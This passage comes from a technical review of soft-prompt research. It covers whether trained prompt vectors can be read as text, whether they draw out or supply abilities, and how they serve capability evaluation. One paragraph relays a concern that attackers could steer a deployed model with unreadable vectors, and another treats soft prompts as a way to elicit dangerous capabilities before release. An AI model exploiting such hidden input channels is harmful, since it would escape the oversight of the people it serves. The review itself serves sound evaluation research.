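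Another approach is to look at how the soft prompt changes the output rather than at the vectors themselves. When comparing the GPT-OSS models' next-token probabilities, Zhang and colleagues picked out the 2,000 positions where the soft prompt most raised the probability of the next token. The most common tokens there were "?", "But" and "Check". The most common tokens where it most lowered the probability were "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. The student tends to state a result and move on without the prompt, but with it the student first questions the result, as the teacher does.

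This description is clear and in plain English, so the researchers replaced the soft prompt with a written instruction to question and check each intermediate result before moving on. They also tried a longer version that mentioned second methods and edge cases, a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully, and a higher reasoning-effort setting.

| Added to the student | Share of the KL gap closed |
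|---|---|
| Soft prompt, fully trained | 86.8% |
| Soft prompt after 40 updates | 78% |
| Instruction to check each result | 2.1% |
| The soft prompt's random starting tokens | 2% |
| Longer instruction to verify | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction | 1.1% |
| Higher reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The best instruction scored one point higher than the neutral one and no higher than 256 random tokens, so its content had hardly any effect on this measure.

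Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". They tried two handwritten checking instructions on one model, and didn't use any of the programs that search for better wordings. They also didn't show the student a few of the teacher's worked solutions. These might do much better than instructions, because they would convey when to check as well as the general idea.

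KL divergence is also a demanding measure, because the gap closes only if the student becomes more likely to write "But" in the same places as the teacher and by about the same amount. An instruction could make the student check its work more often, and even solve more problems, without closing the gap if the checks came at different points. The researchers didn't report how many problems the student solved with each instruction.

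They did establish that a correct one-sentence summary of this prompt cannot replace it. The masking test suggests a reason. The prompt seemed to affect different tokens of the answer differently, and "Check your work" doesn't specify when to check or how strongly to doubt each step.

### Asking the model

The frozen model responds to the vectors, so it may be able to describe them. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces a method called InSPEcT based on this idea. The method first runs the model on the soft prompt and saves the internal vectors from one layer. It then runs the model on a text that lists several task descriptions and ends in a row of placeholder tokens. At a chosen layer of this second run, it replaces the placeholders' vectors with the saved ones, and the model continues the list. If the saved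 vectors represent a task, the next item should describe that task.

The researchers tested this on classification prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for two Llama models. For a news prompt, one output was "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world", which names all four labels. The best descriptions contained every label and overlapped heavily with reference descriptions the researchers had written (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). Longer prompts and prompts with higher task accuracy gave better descriptions. The link with accuracy suggests that the descriptions weren't just guesses at common tasks, because such guesses would have been equally good for badly trained prompts.

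InSPEcT also picked up shortcuts that the researchers hadn't put in the task description. SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, accidentally contains words that mostly occur with one label. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on it and asked the model which features it used for each label. These shortcut words began to appear in the answers early in training. When an answer mentioned one, the model also tended to predict the associated label too often for sentences containing that word, but on average there was no such bias when the answer didn't mention it. An auditor would want to find this sort of fault, though the evidence is a correlation, since the researchers didn't edit a description and test whether the behaviour changed with it.

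A practical problem with InSPEcT is choosing which layer to copy from and which to copy into. The Llama models have 32 layers, which gives 1,024 combinations. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) found that most of them produce nonsense. The researchers searched for the best combination by comparing the outputs with the true task descriptions, which an auditor with an unknown prompt wouldn't have. An auditor could instead choose the layers on known prompts and reuse them on new ones, but when the researchers tried this on a large collection of classification tasks, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels.

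### Training a prompt inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* changes the training so that the model can describe the prompt when asked. Its targets were behaviours with known wording. For "Be concise", the teacher was Gemma with that instruction, and the student was Gemma with four trained vectors in its place. When trained in the usual way, at the start of the user's message, the vectors closed 97% of the KL gap. But when the researchers asked the model what the instruction at the start of the message meant, it gave answers like "Rewrite." When a prompt made the model reply in Spanish, the model described the instruction in Spanish, so the prompt was also affecting the description.

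The researchers then trained the vectors inside short frames such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___", switching between frames so that the vectors wouldn't depend on any one of them. The resulting vectors closed 99% of the gap, and when the model was asked about them, its output was "Be concise." For the Spanish prompt, the output was now in English: "Please respond in Spanish."

To compare the prompts inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits an internal vector into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The real instruction "Be concise" activated 532 features in a middle layer. The ordinary soft prompt activated only 5 of these, mostly features that respond to noise and anomalies. The framed prompt activated 36, including features for brevity and summaries. Of the 210 features for the Spanish instruction,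 the ordinary soft prompt activated 10 and the framed prompt 27.

An overlap of 36 out of 532 is still only 7%. The framed prompt shares the features that matter most for a description, but the model doesn't process it the same way as the English words. The targets were also easy, because both behaviours came from short instructions and the frame already presents the soft prompt as a command.

A harder test used a target style that didn't come from a written prompt. The researchers altered Gemma's internal vectors directly so that it wrote in a dark literary style, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. Here the framed prompt did worse than the ordinary one, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76%. When the model was asked about the framed prompt, it suggested "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which fits the style quite well, but its answers also included an instruction to channel a writer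 called Iaeb Jagthos, who doesn't exist. The framed prompt activated 73 of the 3,579 features that the altered model had activated, and none of the strongest ones.

Context also mattered in *Your Model Already Knows*. In a small arithmetic experiment, the model couldn't describe a trained prompt that appeared alone, but it often gave an exact description when the query kept the context from training.

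### Translating soft prompts into text

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into words. They first trained thousands of soft prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each made of 20 vectors and each for a different task with a known description. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model to take each soft prompt's vectors as input and write the description of its task.

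On new classification tasks, the translator recovered 80% of the labels. For a task whose labels were types of medicine, it listed antiviral, antibiotic, analgesic and antifungal, but missed antipyretic and wrongly added antiseptic. A second translator, trained on a more varied set of 539 language tasks, wrote whole instructions. Its mistakes are harder to spot because its instructions are always plausible. For example, it described a prompt for rating film reviews as a way to sort messages into invitations, calls for retweets and general information.

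The researchers also used the translations as hard prompts in place of the vectors. On a measure of overlap with the correct outputs, the soft prompts averaged 0.70 and the translations 0.22. The translations therefore reached 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions. The 0.22 slightly overstates how well a typical translation works, because the researchers made ten for each task and kept the one that worked best on the training examples.

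Even a perfect translation would have left most of the gap, because the original human-written instructions did only slightly better on the same tasks. Each soft prompt was trained on up to 450 examples, which could teach it the exact form of the expected answers, their usual length and the habits of whoever wrote them. A short task description leaves out nearly all of this. Kongsomjit and colleagues also write that their translator can describe a task but not how the prompt helps to solve it, because its training data contained only task descriptions.

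*Your Model Already Knows* used a more indirect method for its object-detection prompts. With the soft prompt active, the model described the objects in each training image and then condensed those descriptions into one written instruction. The researchers tested the instruction on the frozen model without the trained vectors. As a control, they repeated the procedure with no soft prompt at any stage.

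| Input to the frozen model | Average detection score |
|---|---|
| Object names only | 10.8 |
| Instruction written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

The 12.5 matches the best result from a program designed to search for good written prompts, but the control shows that nearly all of the improvement comes from having the model describe the images. The soft prompt added only 0.3 on average, helping on ten image collections and hurting on the other ten. Repeat runs in this study varied by 20% to 28%, so the difference could easily be chance. The 14.7 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers used test results to choose the position of each soft prompt.

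### Does readability cost performance?

Patel and colleagues require a readable prompt to be faithful, meaning that the text captures what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand it. Hard prompts are always faithful because the text is the prompt. The researchers therefore used a program that searches for hard prompts by reinforcement learning. As a stand-in for scrutability, they added a reward for text to which a larger language model assigns high probability. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative with a small GPT-2 model.

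| What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and predictable text | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Predictable text only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

Patel and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance, but their results show only that accuracy fell as the text became more predictable. None of the three prompts mentions film reviews. With 15 tokens, rewarding predictability alone produced the word "Info" repeated over and over, which is predictable but meaningless. The researchers suspect that predictability is a poor stand-in for readability. The framed prompts are better evidence on this question, but their results are mixed. Performance did not drop with "Be concise" but fell ten points with the literary style.

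The prompt in the first row of the table, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", consists of ordinary English words and works, but no one can say why. Unreadable prompts therefore aren't limited to soft vectors, and can turn up whenever a search optimises only for results.

### Can an unreadable prompt still be elicitation?

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023), report that soft prompts lie in parts of the embedding space away from natural language, and argue that comparing them with written prompts may therefore be misleading. They also see a security risk, because someone could manipulate a deployed model with vectors that nobody can read. The title suggests a broader objection: the model saw only embeddings of real tokens in pretraining, so its responses to other vectors could be accidents of its weights that soft prompt training exploits.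 On this view, a soft prompt resembles the specially crafted noise that makes an image classifier mistake one object for another, which reveals a weakness in the classifier rather than a hidden skill.

Some evidence supports this. In the middle layer, the ordinary "Be concise" prompt produced internal vectors so unlike those of normal text that the sparse autoencoder's error was about 50 times its level on random tokens. But pure accidents of one model's weights shouldn't help a different model. *Your Model Already Knows* loaded prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. They improved detection on 13 of 20 image collections and worsened it on 7, for a small average gain. The vectors also transferred better than the written instructions distilled from them on 18 of the 20 collections. Part of what these prompts encode evidently isn't specific to one set of weights,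 although two models from the same developer may share some quirks.

The conciseness experiment also shows that a soft prompt can be unreadable, and even act through unusual internal states, while drawing out an ability the model already had. Gemma can be concise, since two English words are enough to make it so. The ordinary soft prompt reproduced 97% of the effect of those words, yet its nearest words were gibberish, the model couldn't describe it properly, and it shared almost no features with the real instruction. The framed prompt produced nearly the same behaviour and was readable, so readability depended on how the researchers trained the vectors, not on whether the model had the ability.

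A soft prompt that can be put into words doesn't necessarily draw out something the model already knew. Some of what InSPEcT extracted from the SNLI prompts was a set of accidental patterns in that dataset. The model may have known the words involved, but the link between those words and SNLI's labels probably came from the examples used to train the prompt.

Bailey and colleagues' objection has more force against the stronger claim that a user could have got the same behaviour by typing. A user can get concise answers that way, but nobody has shown that typed text can match the mathematics prompt. Whether this matters depends on what the soft prompt is for. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025), which uses soft prompts to test models for concerning capabilities, interprets Bailey and colleagues as saying that soft prompts are adversarially exploitative, and replies that using every available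 means is the aim. That is reasonable for finding out the most a model can be made to do, including by an attacker with access to its inputs, but less helpful for predicting what ordinary users will see.

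## Could the soft prompt be supplying the ability itself?

A trained soft prompt may add information from its training examples as well as draw out what the model already knows. Researchers first argued about this in 2021, when they disagreed over how many facts language models had learned. The problem has since become more serious, because soft prompts can work even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

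### The dispute over factual recall

BERT, an early Google model, predicts missing words, so researchers can test its knowledge with sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". One test set in the LAMA benchmark has a handwritten sentence for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth or manufacturer. With these sentences, the smaller standard version of BERT gets 31.1% of the answers right. Qin and Eisner trained a soft prompt for each relation on other facts of the same kind and raised the score to 47.7%, or 50.7% with a weighted mixture of many prompts. Prompts that started as random vectors scored 0.7% before training and 48.1% afterwards. Based on these results, they claimed that language models know more than anyone had realised.

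No fact appeared in both the training set and the test set. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help to work out where John Donne was born, so it seemed safe to attribute every correct answer to the model rather than the soft prompt.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this assumption was wrong. Their own soft prompts raised the score to 48.6%, but they found that facts of the same kind follow patterns. For example, French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages, and Antarctica is the answer to 72% of those about continents. They built two simple predictors from the training facts, without any language model. One always gave the most common answer for the relation and scored 17.3%. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, also used the words in the subject's name and scored 24.6%. It learned that anything with "football"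 in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and it got 62% of the manufacturers right because product names such as "Chevrolet Impala" can include the manufacturer's name.

| Kind of relation | Naive Bayes, no language model | BERT, handwritten prompt | BERT, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer belongs to one subject (capitals) | 0.3% | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| Many subjects share an answer (place of birth) | 28.6% | 32.4% | 54.1% |
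| Many-to-many (shares a border with) | 21.8% | 24.7% | 40.1% |
| All | 24.6% | 31.1% | 48.6% |

The soft prompts gained the most where the training facts were the most useful. For capitals, where those facts were almost no help, the soft prompts did worse than the handwritten ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that good prompts for capitals are rare and hard to find by gradient descent. The capitals row covers only two relations, so it isn't conclusive, but the result is what one would expect if much of the gain elsewhere came from the training facts.

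Zhong and colleagues tested this directly by training prompts for a network with BERT's design and random weights. Such a network contains no facts, so any correct answers must come from the prompts' training data. They worried that training might fail on a fully random network, which would understate how much prompts can learn from the data, so they also tried a milder control that kept BERT's trained layers and randomised only its word embeddings. A good search could find prompts that recovered a non-trivial number of "facts" from a network with random weights. These prompts exploited both the most common answers and subtler patterns in names.

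Learning the common answers doesn't explain all of the gain. When Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy ones, which the random controls could predict, and hard ones, their soft prompts outperformed earlier methods on both. The gain also hardly shrank on a version of the test without easily guessed names, where the handwritten prompts scored 21.8% and the soft prompts 38.4%. Soft prompts still did somewhat better in a stricter test that Qin and Eisner had run earlier, where learning the common answers couldn't help because no answer in the test set appeared as an answer in training.

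Subtracting the naive Bayes score from 48.6% doesn't give the model's share, because BERT may also know many of the facts that a simple predictor can guess. The remainder, 24.0%, is lower than BERT's score with handwritten prompts. BERT did know more than the handwritten prompts revealed, but the rise of 17.5 points overstates how much more. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still called it unclear whether trained prompts were leaking new knowledge into the models.

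### Prefixes on a random GPT-2

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used a network with random weights as a control when testing for knowledge of grammar. They reasoned that if a prompt works on a trained model and fails on a random one, the ability must have come from pretraining. They used prefix tuning on GPT-2, with 20 or 200 trained positions, to label words and phrases in English sentences. They then repeated the training on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

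| Task | Always the most common label | Random GPT-2 with prefix | Pretrained GPT-2 with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6% | 13.1% | 94.3% |
| Type of phrase | 35.7% | 36.0% | 86.7% |
| Type of named entity | 15.9% | 15.9% | 93.8% |
| Role in the sentence | 33.4% | 33.4% | 85.5% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| Random part-of-speech tags | 6.6% | 7.7% | 74.5% |

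On the first five tasks, the random network with a trained prefix did little better than always predicting the most common label. Small classifiers trained on the random network's internal vectors did much better, scoring up to 47.9% on parts of speech. Li and colleagues concluded that prefixes learn little by themselves, and that the high scores on the pretrained model therefore show what GPT-2 had learned.

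The last row complicates this conclusion. In that task, every distinct word had a random tag, so "brand" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. GPT-2 can't have learned these tags in pretraining, because they hadn't been assigned yet. The prefix still reached 74.5% on the pretrained model. It must therefore have supplied the tags itself, while relying on GPT-2's ability to tell words apart.

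The random network scored only 7.7% on the same task, so the control missed nearly all of what the prefix could supply. Prompts work much better on a pretrained model than on a random one, even when the task is unrelated to pretraining. A prompt's failure on a random network therefore doesn't prove that the pretrained model already had the ability.

Li and colleagues conclude instead that random-label tasks are a poor measure of what a prefix learns by itself, since the result also depends on the model. That's a fair point for rating probing methods, but testing whether a particular prompt supplied an ability requires knowing what it can supply to that particular model. A soft prompt would probably have scored below 74.5%, since it has less room for a list of tags than a prefix of the same length.

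### An untrained transformer that predicts coin flips

Soft prompts sometimes work on random networks. Genewein and colleagues also trained six-vector prompts for an untrained one-layer transformer. They used two tasks, the coins of random bias on which the networks described earlier had been pretrained, and the mixture of two coins. On both, the prompted network's predictions were close to the best possible over the 50 flips used in training.

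This takes more than a fixed answer, because the network has to adjust its predictions to each new coin. For coins of random bias, the ideal predictor's rule, after h heads in n flips, can be rewritten as

`(h + 1) / (n + 2) = [n / (n + 2)] × (h / n) + [2 / (n + 2)] × (1 / 2)`

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the observed share of heads and a starting guess of one half. After three heads in four flips, for example, it gives 4/6 × 0.75 + 2/6 × 0.5 = 0.67.

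Attention computes averages of this form. If a random attention head gives every flip about the same weight, its output depends on the share of flips that came up heads, and the prompt vectors add a constant whose weight shrinks as the flips accumulate. If the prompt's exponentiated scores add up to twice that of a single flip, the prompt's weight after n flips is exactly 2/(n + 2). The trained prompts may not work this way, but the example shows why the task is easier for an untrained transformer than it sounds. The network's design does the counting, and the 768 trained numbers only have to turn the count into a good prediction.

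Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. Each new flip partly overwrites an LSTM's internal state, so an untrained one may lose the prompt's information after a few flips, whereas a transformer can attend to the prompt again at every step. After pretraining, the two designs responded to soft prompts in much the same way.

The untrained transformer's predictions deteriorated rapidly after the 50th flip, whereas the pretrained transformer's predictions for a single coin had stayed nearly as good up to the 200th. Lengthening the soft prompt from 6 to 25 vectors made no significant difference, so a shortage of vectors doesn't explain the rapid decline. Unlike the pretrained transformer, the untrained one improved only with soft prompts in the 128-number embedding space. Sequences of real flips did not help, and neither did vectors trained in the two-number space that represents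 heads and tails.

### A prompt that contains the answers

Hsu and Lai prove that success on random networks isn't limited to coin flips. Their network has one attention layer with a single head and no feedforward part. It takes a query x, a short list of numbers, and outputs one number. All its weights are random draws from normal distributions.

The target can be any function f that doesn't change too abruptly. Formally, there must be a constant C and an exponent α between 0 and 1 such that f(x) and f(x′) never differ by more than C times the distance between x and x′, raised to the power α. The queries must come from a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d. The prompt-maker has n example points, drawn uniformly from this surface, with labels that may contain bounded noise. With probability 1 over the random weights, there is then a soft prompt of n vectors, the same for every query, for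 which

`average squared error = O( n^(−2α/(2α + d)) × (log n)^(1 + 3d/2) )`

A long enough prompt can therefore make the error arbitrarily small. For noisy data, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The proof gives a recipe for the prompt, with one vector per example. To encode an example with position xᵢ and label yᵢ, Hsu and Lai solve a small set of linear equations for the vector's entries. Most of the equations make the vector attract more attention the closer the query is to xᵢ. One makes the vector's value equal to yᵢ, and one raises the attention on the whole prompt so that the query's attention to itself becomes negligible. There are only two more equations than there are numbers in the query, so a network with wide enough vectors almost certainly has a solution. The output is then approximately

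`Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)`

This is an average of the example labels, weighted by how close each example is to the query, and h sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. If only two examples are nearby, with labels 3 and 5 and weights 0.9 and 0.3, the network outputs (2.7 + 1.5) / 1.2 = 3.5. Statisticians have used this method, called kernel regression, since the 1960s.

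The soft prompt here plainly supplies the ability. It contains every example along with its answer, and the random network only averages them.

The cost is high, however. With α = 1 and queries on a two-dimensional surface, the error falls roughly as 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold takes about 100 times as many vectors. In ten dimensions, it takes about a million times as many. The vectors also have to get longer, in the sense of having larger entries. For a fully random network whose internal vectors have D numbers each, their length is at most of the order of

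`n^(2/(2α + d)) / D + √D`

In both examples, the first term grows tenfold when the error falls to a tenth. The theorem also covers only networks that output a single number, so it doesn't show whether a soft prompt could make a random network write a proof.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved an earlier theorem, in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, for a transformer with specially designed weights. Given the right soft prompt, the same transformer can approximate any function from one sequence to another in a broad class of continuous functions. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid, number every possible function on that grid, and design the transformer to read a function's number from the prompt and compute that function.

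Even if the abilities are in the weights and the prompt only picks one, the prompt can hold as much information as a full table of answers. Suppose the input and the output are each a pair of numbers, and each number has ten possible values. There are then 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, which makes 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, different functions. Picking one takes 200 digits, the same number it takes to write out all 100 answers at two digits each. A prompt that can select any of these functions therefore has to be as long as the table. A shorter prompt can select from fewer functions, so more of the ability must come from the weights.

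### What prompts cannot supply

Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a single-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, there are two examples that no soft prompt, however long, can fit exactly. Both inputs end in the same token, but the network has to produce a different output at that position for each. Because the last token is the same, the prompt's contribution to the attention output there points in the same direction for both inputs, and only its size can vary. Roughly speaking, no prompt can fit both examples if they need contributions in opposite directions.

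In their experiments on three such sets, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, while a small LoRA change to the feedforward layer fitted the same examples almost perfectly. This is consistent with Hsu and Lai's result because their queries are single tokens, so two different queries always have different last tokens and can draw on different parts of the prompt. The two-example proof doesn't extend to deep models, where earlier layers mix the rest of the text into the last token.

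For deep networks, Wang and colleagues show that if every layer's output always changes by less than its input does, two different inputs can never produce identical outputs, whatever the prompt. Large prompt vectors can break this condition because they make attention more sensitive. When the researchers trained a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, its overall magnitude kept growing until the training loss levelled off. This growth may be how training gets around such limits in practice.

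Another of their theorems shows that, for any single-layer transformer, some sets of n examples can't be fitted with fewer than n prompt vectors, as long as n is smaller than the embedding dimension. Hsu and Lai likewise use one vector per example. Neither result establishes how many examples each vector can store in a large language model, but both suggest that it is hard to store unrelated answers individually in a prompt with far fewer vectors than training examples.

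Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, reach sharper conclusions about prompts made of ordinary tokens. If a prompt is much shorter than the answer, its effect on the average token fades as the answer gets longer. If it is much longer than the answer, it can outweigh the question, so the model gives the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Both results describe extreme cases, and the lengths at which the effects appear depend on the model. Soft prompts can probably delay the fading by using larger vectors, which attract more attention.

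Part of the argument about short prompts is that there are far fewer of them than there are long answers, so a short prompt can't specify an arbitrary long answer. The model has to provide most of the answer.

### Why a prompt that exists may never turn up

These theorems show that certain prompts exist, but not that ordinary training would find them. Hsu and Lai calculate their vectors directly from the network's weights and make them as large as necessary. Training adjusts vectors in a limited number of small steps, so it may not reach the same ones.

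A prompt that solves a task can exist even when training gives no sign of it, as Hsu and Lai's own experiments show. In these experiments, networks with random attention weights had to learn a smooth function on a sphere. When the embedding and output stages were fixed and simple, prompts trained by gradient descent did slightly better than the calculated ones as the number of vectors grew. When those stages were random too, the calculated prompts still worked, but the trained ones learned nothing meaningful. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to numerical problems, since the random weights made the attention scores far too large for gradient methods to handle.

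Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, a survey of such theorems, also note that the theorems generally often leave open whether training can reach the solution. For hard prompts, Yu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a good enough prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

The theorems therefore rule out the general argument that pretraining must have taught a model whatever a soft prompt can make it do. They don't show that any particular prompt works by supplying the answers. Zhang and colleagues' 256 vectors, trained for 200 steps, are very different from a calculated table of examples. We need experiments to find out what a given prompt contributes.

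### Controls for a claim of elicitation

Prompt length is the easiest thing to control. A short prompt has less room to store answers, which is why Erkan and colleagues limited theirs to ten vectors in their benchmark study. The two-vector prompt that raised GPT-OSS-Swallow's mathematics score by about 7 points is better evidence of elicitation, per point gained, than the 256-vector prompt that raised it by 13. Two vectors can't hold thousands of worked solutions, though they could still hold a general habit such as checking one's work. Reporting how large the vectors have become would also help, since Hsu and Lai's construction depends on their size as well as their number.

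The test also has to be one that the prompt can't pass by using patterns from its training examples. The dispute over BERT showed that new questions aren't enough, because they can share answers with the training examples. Qin and Eisner's split is a better model because its training and test sets have no answers in common. A task that played no part in training is better still, provided that it requires the same ability. If a prompt trained on algebra also improves performance on geometry, the improvement is hard to explain by stored algebra answers.

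Yu and colleagues show why such a test matters. They prove that for some models and tasks, a long enough hard prompt can fit every training example and still fail on nearly everything else. By their formula, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a prompt of about 350 tokens can fit 1,000 examples and fail on 90% of other inputs. Soft prompts carry the same risk. Yu and colleagues also prove that for hard prompts, the risk goes away once the examples sufficiently outnumber the prompt's tokens. That guarantee depends on the number of possible hard prompts being finite, so it doesn't extend to soft prompts, which can vary continuously.

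Long answers are better evidence of the model's own ability than short ones. A prompt can raise the score on one-word answers just by making the most common word more likely, which explains much of the gain with BERT. That can't produce correct solutions of several thousand tokens when every problem needs a different one. The answers should also run well past the length used in training, since that is where the untrained transformer failed in the coin experiment.

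To test how much a prompt can add to the model, researchers could train one on an assignment that pretraining can't have contained, like Li and colleagues' random tags, using the same length and number of training steps as for the real task. If the prompt learns the random assignment well, then success on the real task is weak evidence of prior knowledge. If it learns almost nothing, the real task probably drew on something the model already had. However, a prompt that can't store a list of random labels may still be able to supply a rule that applies to every case, because the rule takes up less room.

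The same prompt training should also be run on a network that lacks the ability. A random network is the simplest choice, since any gain there can't come from pretraining. Its learning rate needs separate tuning, or the prompts may fail for the wrong reasons, as the gradient-trained ones did in Hsu and Lai's fully random network. For tasks with long written answers, a random network is too weak to be a useful control. It can't produce a sentence, so it would fail at mathematics even if the prompt contained everything a fluent model needed. A fairer comparison is a weaker language model, such as an early checkpoint from the same pretraining run or a model whose training data left out the subject.

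Random tokens closed only 2% of the KL gap for Zhang and colleagues. This shows that training the vectors matters, but it doesn't test whether the model already had the ability. Testing that would require training a prompt on the same solutions for a model that writes equally fluent text but never learned much mathematics, and measuring how much of the gain remained.

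## Can soft prompts measure what a model is able to do?

Testers often have to find out what a model can do before its release, and a written prompt can badly mislead them. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) tested one model on HellaSwag, where each question offers four ways to continue a text. When the model had to reply with the letter of the best continuation, it got 25.1% right, about the same as guessing. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave to the four continuations, it got 62.7% right. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised the letter score only to 25.7%. Testers can't simply avoid letters, because the same model did better with them on a set of science questions (44.3% against 35.5%).

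A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because developers use tests for these abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to search for a hidden ability more thoroughly. Testers can prompt a version of the model that helps with any request, or they can fine-tune for the specific task by training either the weights or only a soft prompt. Training the weights may teach the model the ability the test was meant to detect. Training a soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged and still allows a much wider search than a person could do by trying different wordings.

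### Scoring knowledge and format separately

Base models are especially hard to test fairly because nobody has trained them to answer a question and stop. In an example from Erkan's blog post, a base model correctly works out the answer to a word problem about seashells, 16, but then repeats the question, answers 8, and continues in a loop. A scoring program that looks for the final answer in a fixed format marks this as wrong.

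Erkan and colleagues trained their ten-vector prompts on 7 models and 7 datasets to remove this problem. About 640 training examples, seen over 80 steps, were enough to teach the format. To check that the prompts weren't teaching the subject as well, the researchers scored each model in two ways:

| | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge accuracy | The correct option is the one the model finds most probable | The correct answer appears anywhere in the response |
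| Format-following accuracy | The response exactly matches one of the options | The response has the required layout |

A second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the open-ended responses. According to the blog post, format-following rose to 90–100% after about 40 steps on multiple-choice questions and about 80 on open-ended ones, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat.

The flat knowledge score is good evidence on multiple-choice questions, where it doesn't depend on what the model writes, but weaker evidence on open-ended ones. There, a model that gives several answers gets credit if any of them is right, so the untuned model's score may be too high. If the soft prompt stopped the model from giving extra answers and also taught it a little, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers also chose 80 steps because format-following had levelled off by then without a gain in knowledge. Their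 result supports using a small, briefly trained prompt to test knowledge, but a prompt trained for longer might well teach the subject.

Erkan and colleagues also propose using soft prompts to choose between base models when a developer has too many candidates to fully post-train each one. They ranked the base models by their scores with soft prompts, then counted how many swaps of neighbouring models would turn that ranking into the ranking after post-training. They found that soft prompts predicted the later ranking more reliably than asking the question alone or adding a few examples.

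That is a low bar, however, because base models often score near zero with ordinary prompts, and according to the blog post, the sorting program then falls back on alphabetical order. One such ranking was about 11 swaps from the post-trained order. Seven models in random order would be 10.5 swaps away on average, so that ranking was no better than chance.

Other tests designed for base models would be a harder comparison for soft prompts. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested four base models on real software problems, then gave each the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and tested them again. The models ranked in the same order both times. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the match could be a coincidence, and the researchers treat it as a consistency check, not as proof that their test predicts the outcome of post-training.

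### Conditional distance

Erkan and colleagues use a prompt of fixed size to get a fairer score. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, by the independent researcher Ross Nordby, instead treats the size of the prompt as the measurement. If one vector is enough to produce a behaviour, the model was already close to it, and if it takes hundreds, the behaviour is far away. For a model M, a set of examples D and a target loss T, the conditional distance is

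`C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T`

where L(M, D, n) is the loss after training a prompt of n vectors. For example, if the loss is 2.0 with one vector, 0.9 with four and 0.4 with sixteen, and these are the only lengths tested, the distance is 4 for a target of 1.0 and 16 for a target of 0.5.

Many tasks have no obvious target, so Nordby mostly uses a second measure, conditional saturation. This is the length beyond which another vector hardly helps:

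`S(M, D) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε`

Here ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round. Since loss normally falls as vectors are added, that version would declare every task saturated from the start, so it is presumably a slip.)

Nordby tried this on Pythia, a family of small open models, using a single consumer graphics card. The table shows some of the losses, measured on examples left out of training. The column headings give the model size in millions of parameters.

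| Vectors | Repeat one token (410M) | Repeat nine tokens (410M) | Find a path (410M) | Chess (70M) | Chess (160M) | Ordinary text (410M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 15.46 | 3.69 | 2.99 | 2.40 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 1.08 | 1.95 | 1.66 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 0.635 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 2.66 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.557 | 0.544 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 2.66 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.588 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 2.66 |
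| 256 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 1.01 | 0.944 | Not tested |
| 512 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.994 | 0.922 | Not tested |
| 1,024 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.995 | 0.910 | Not tested |

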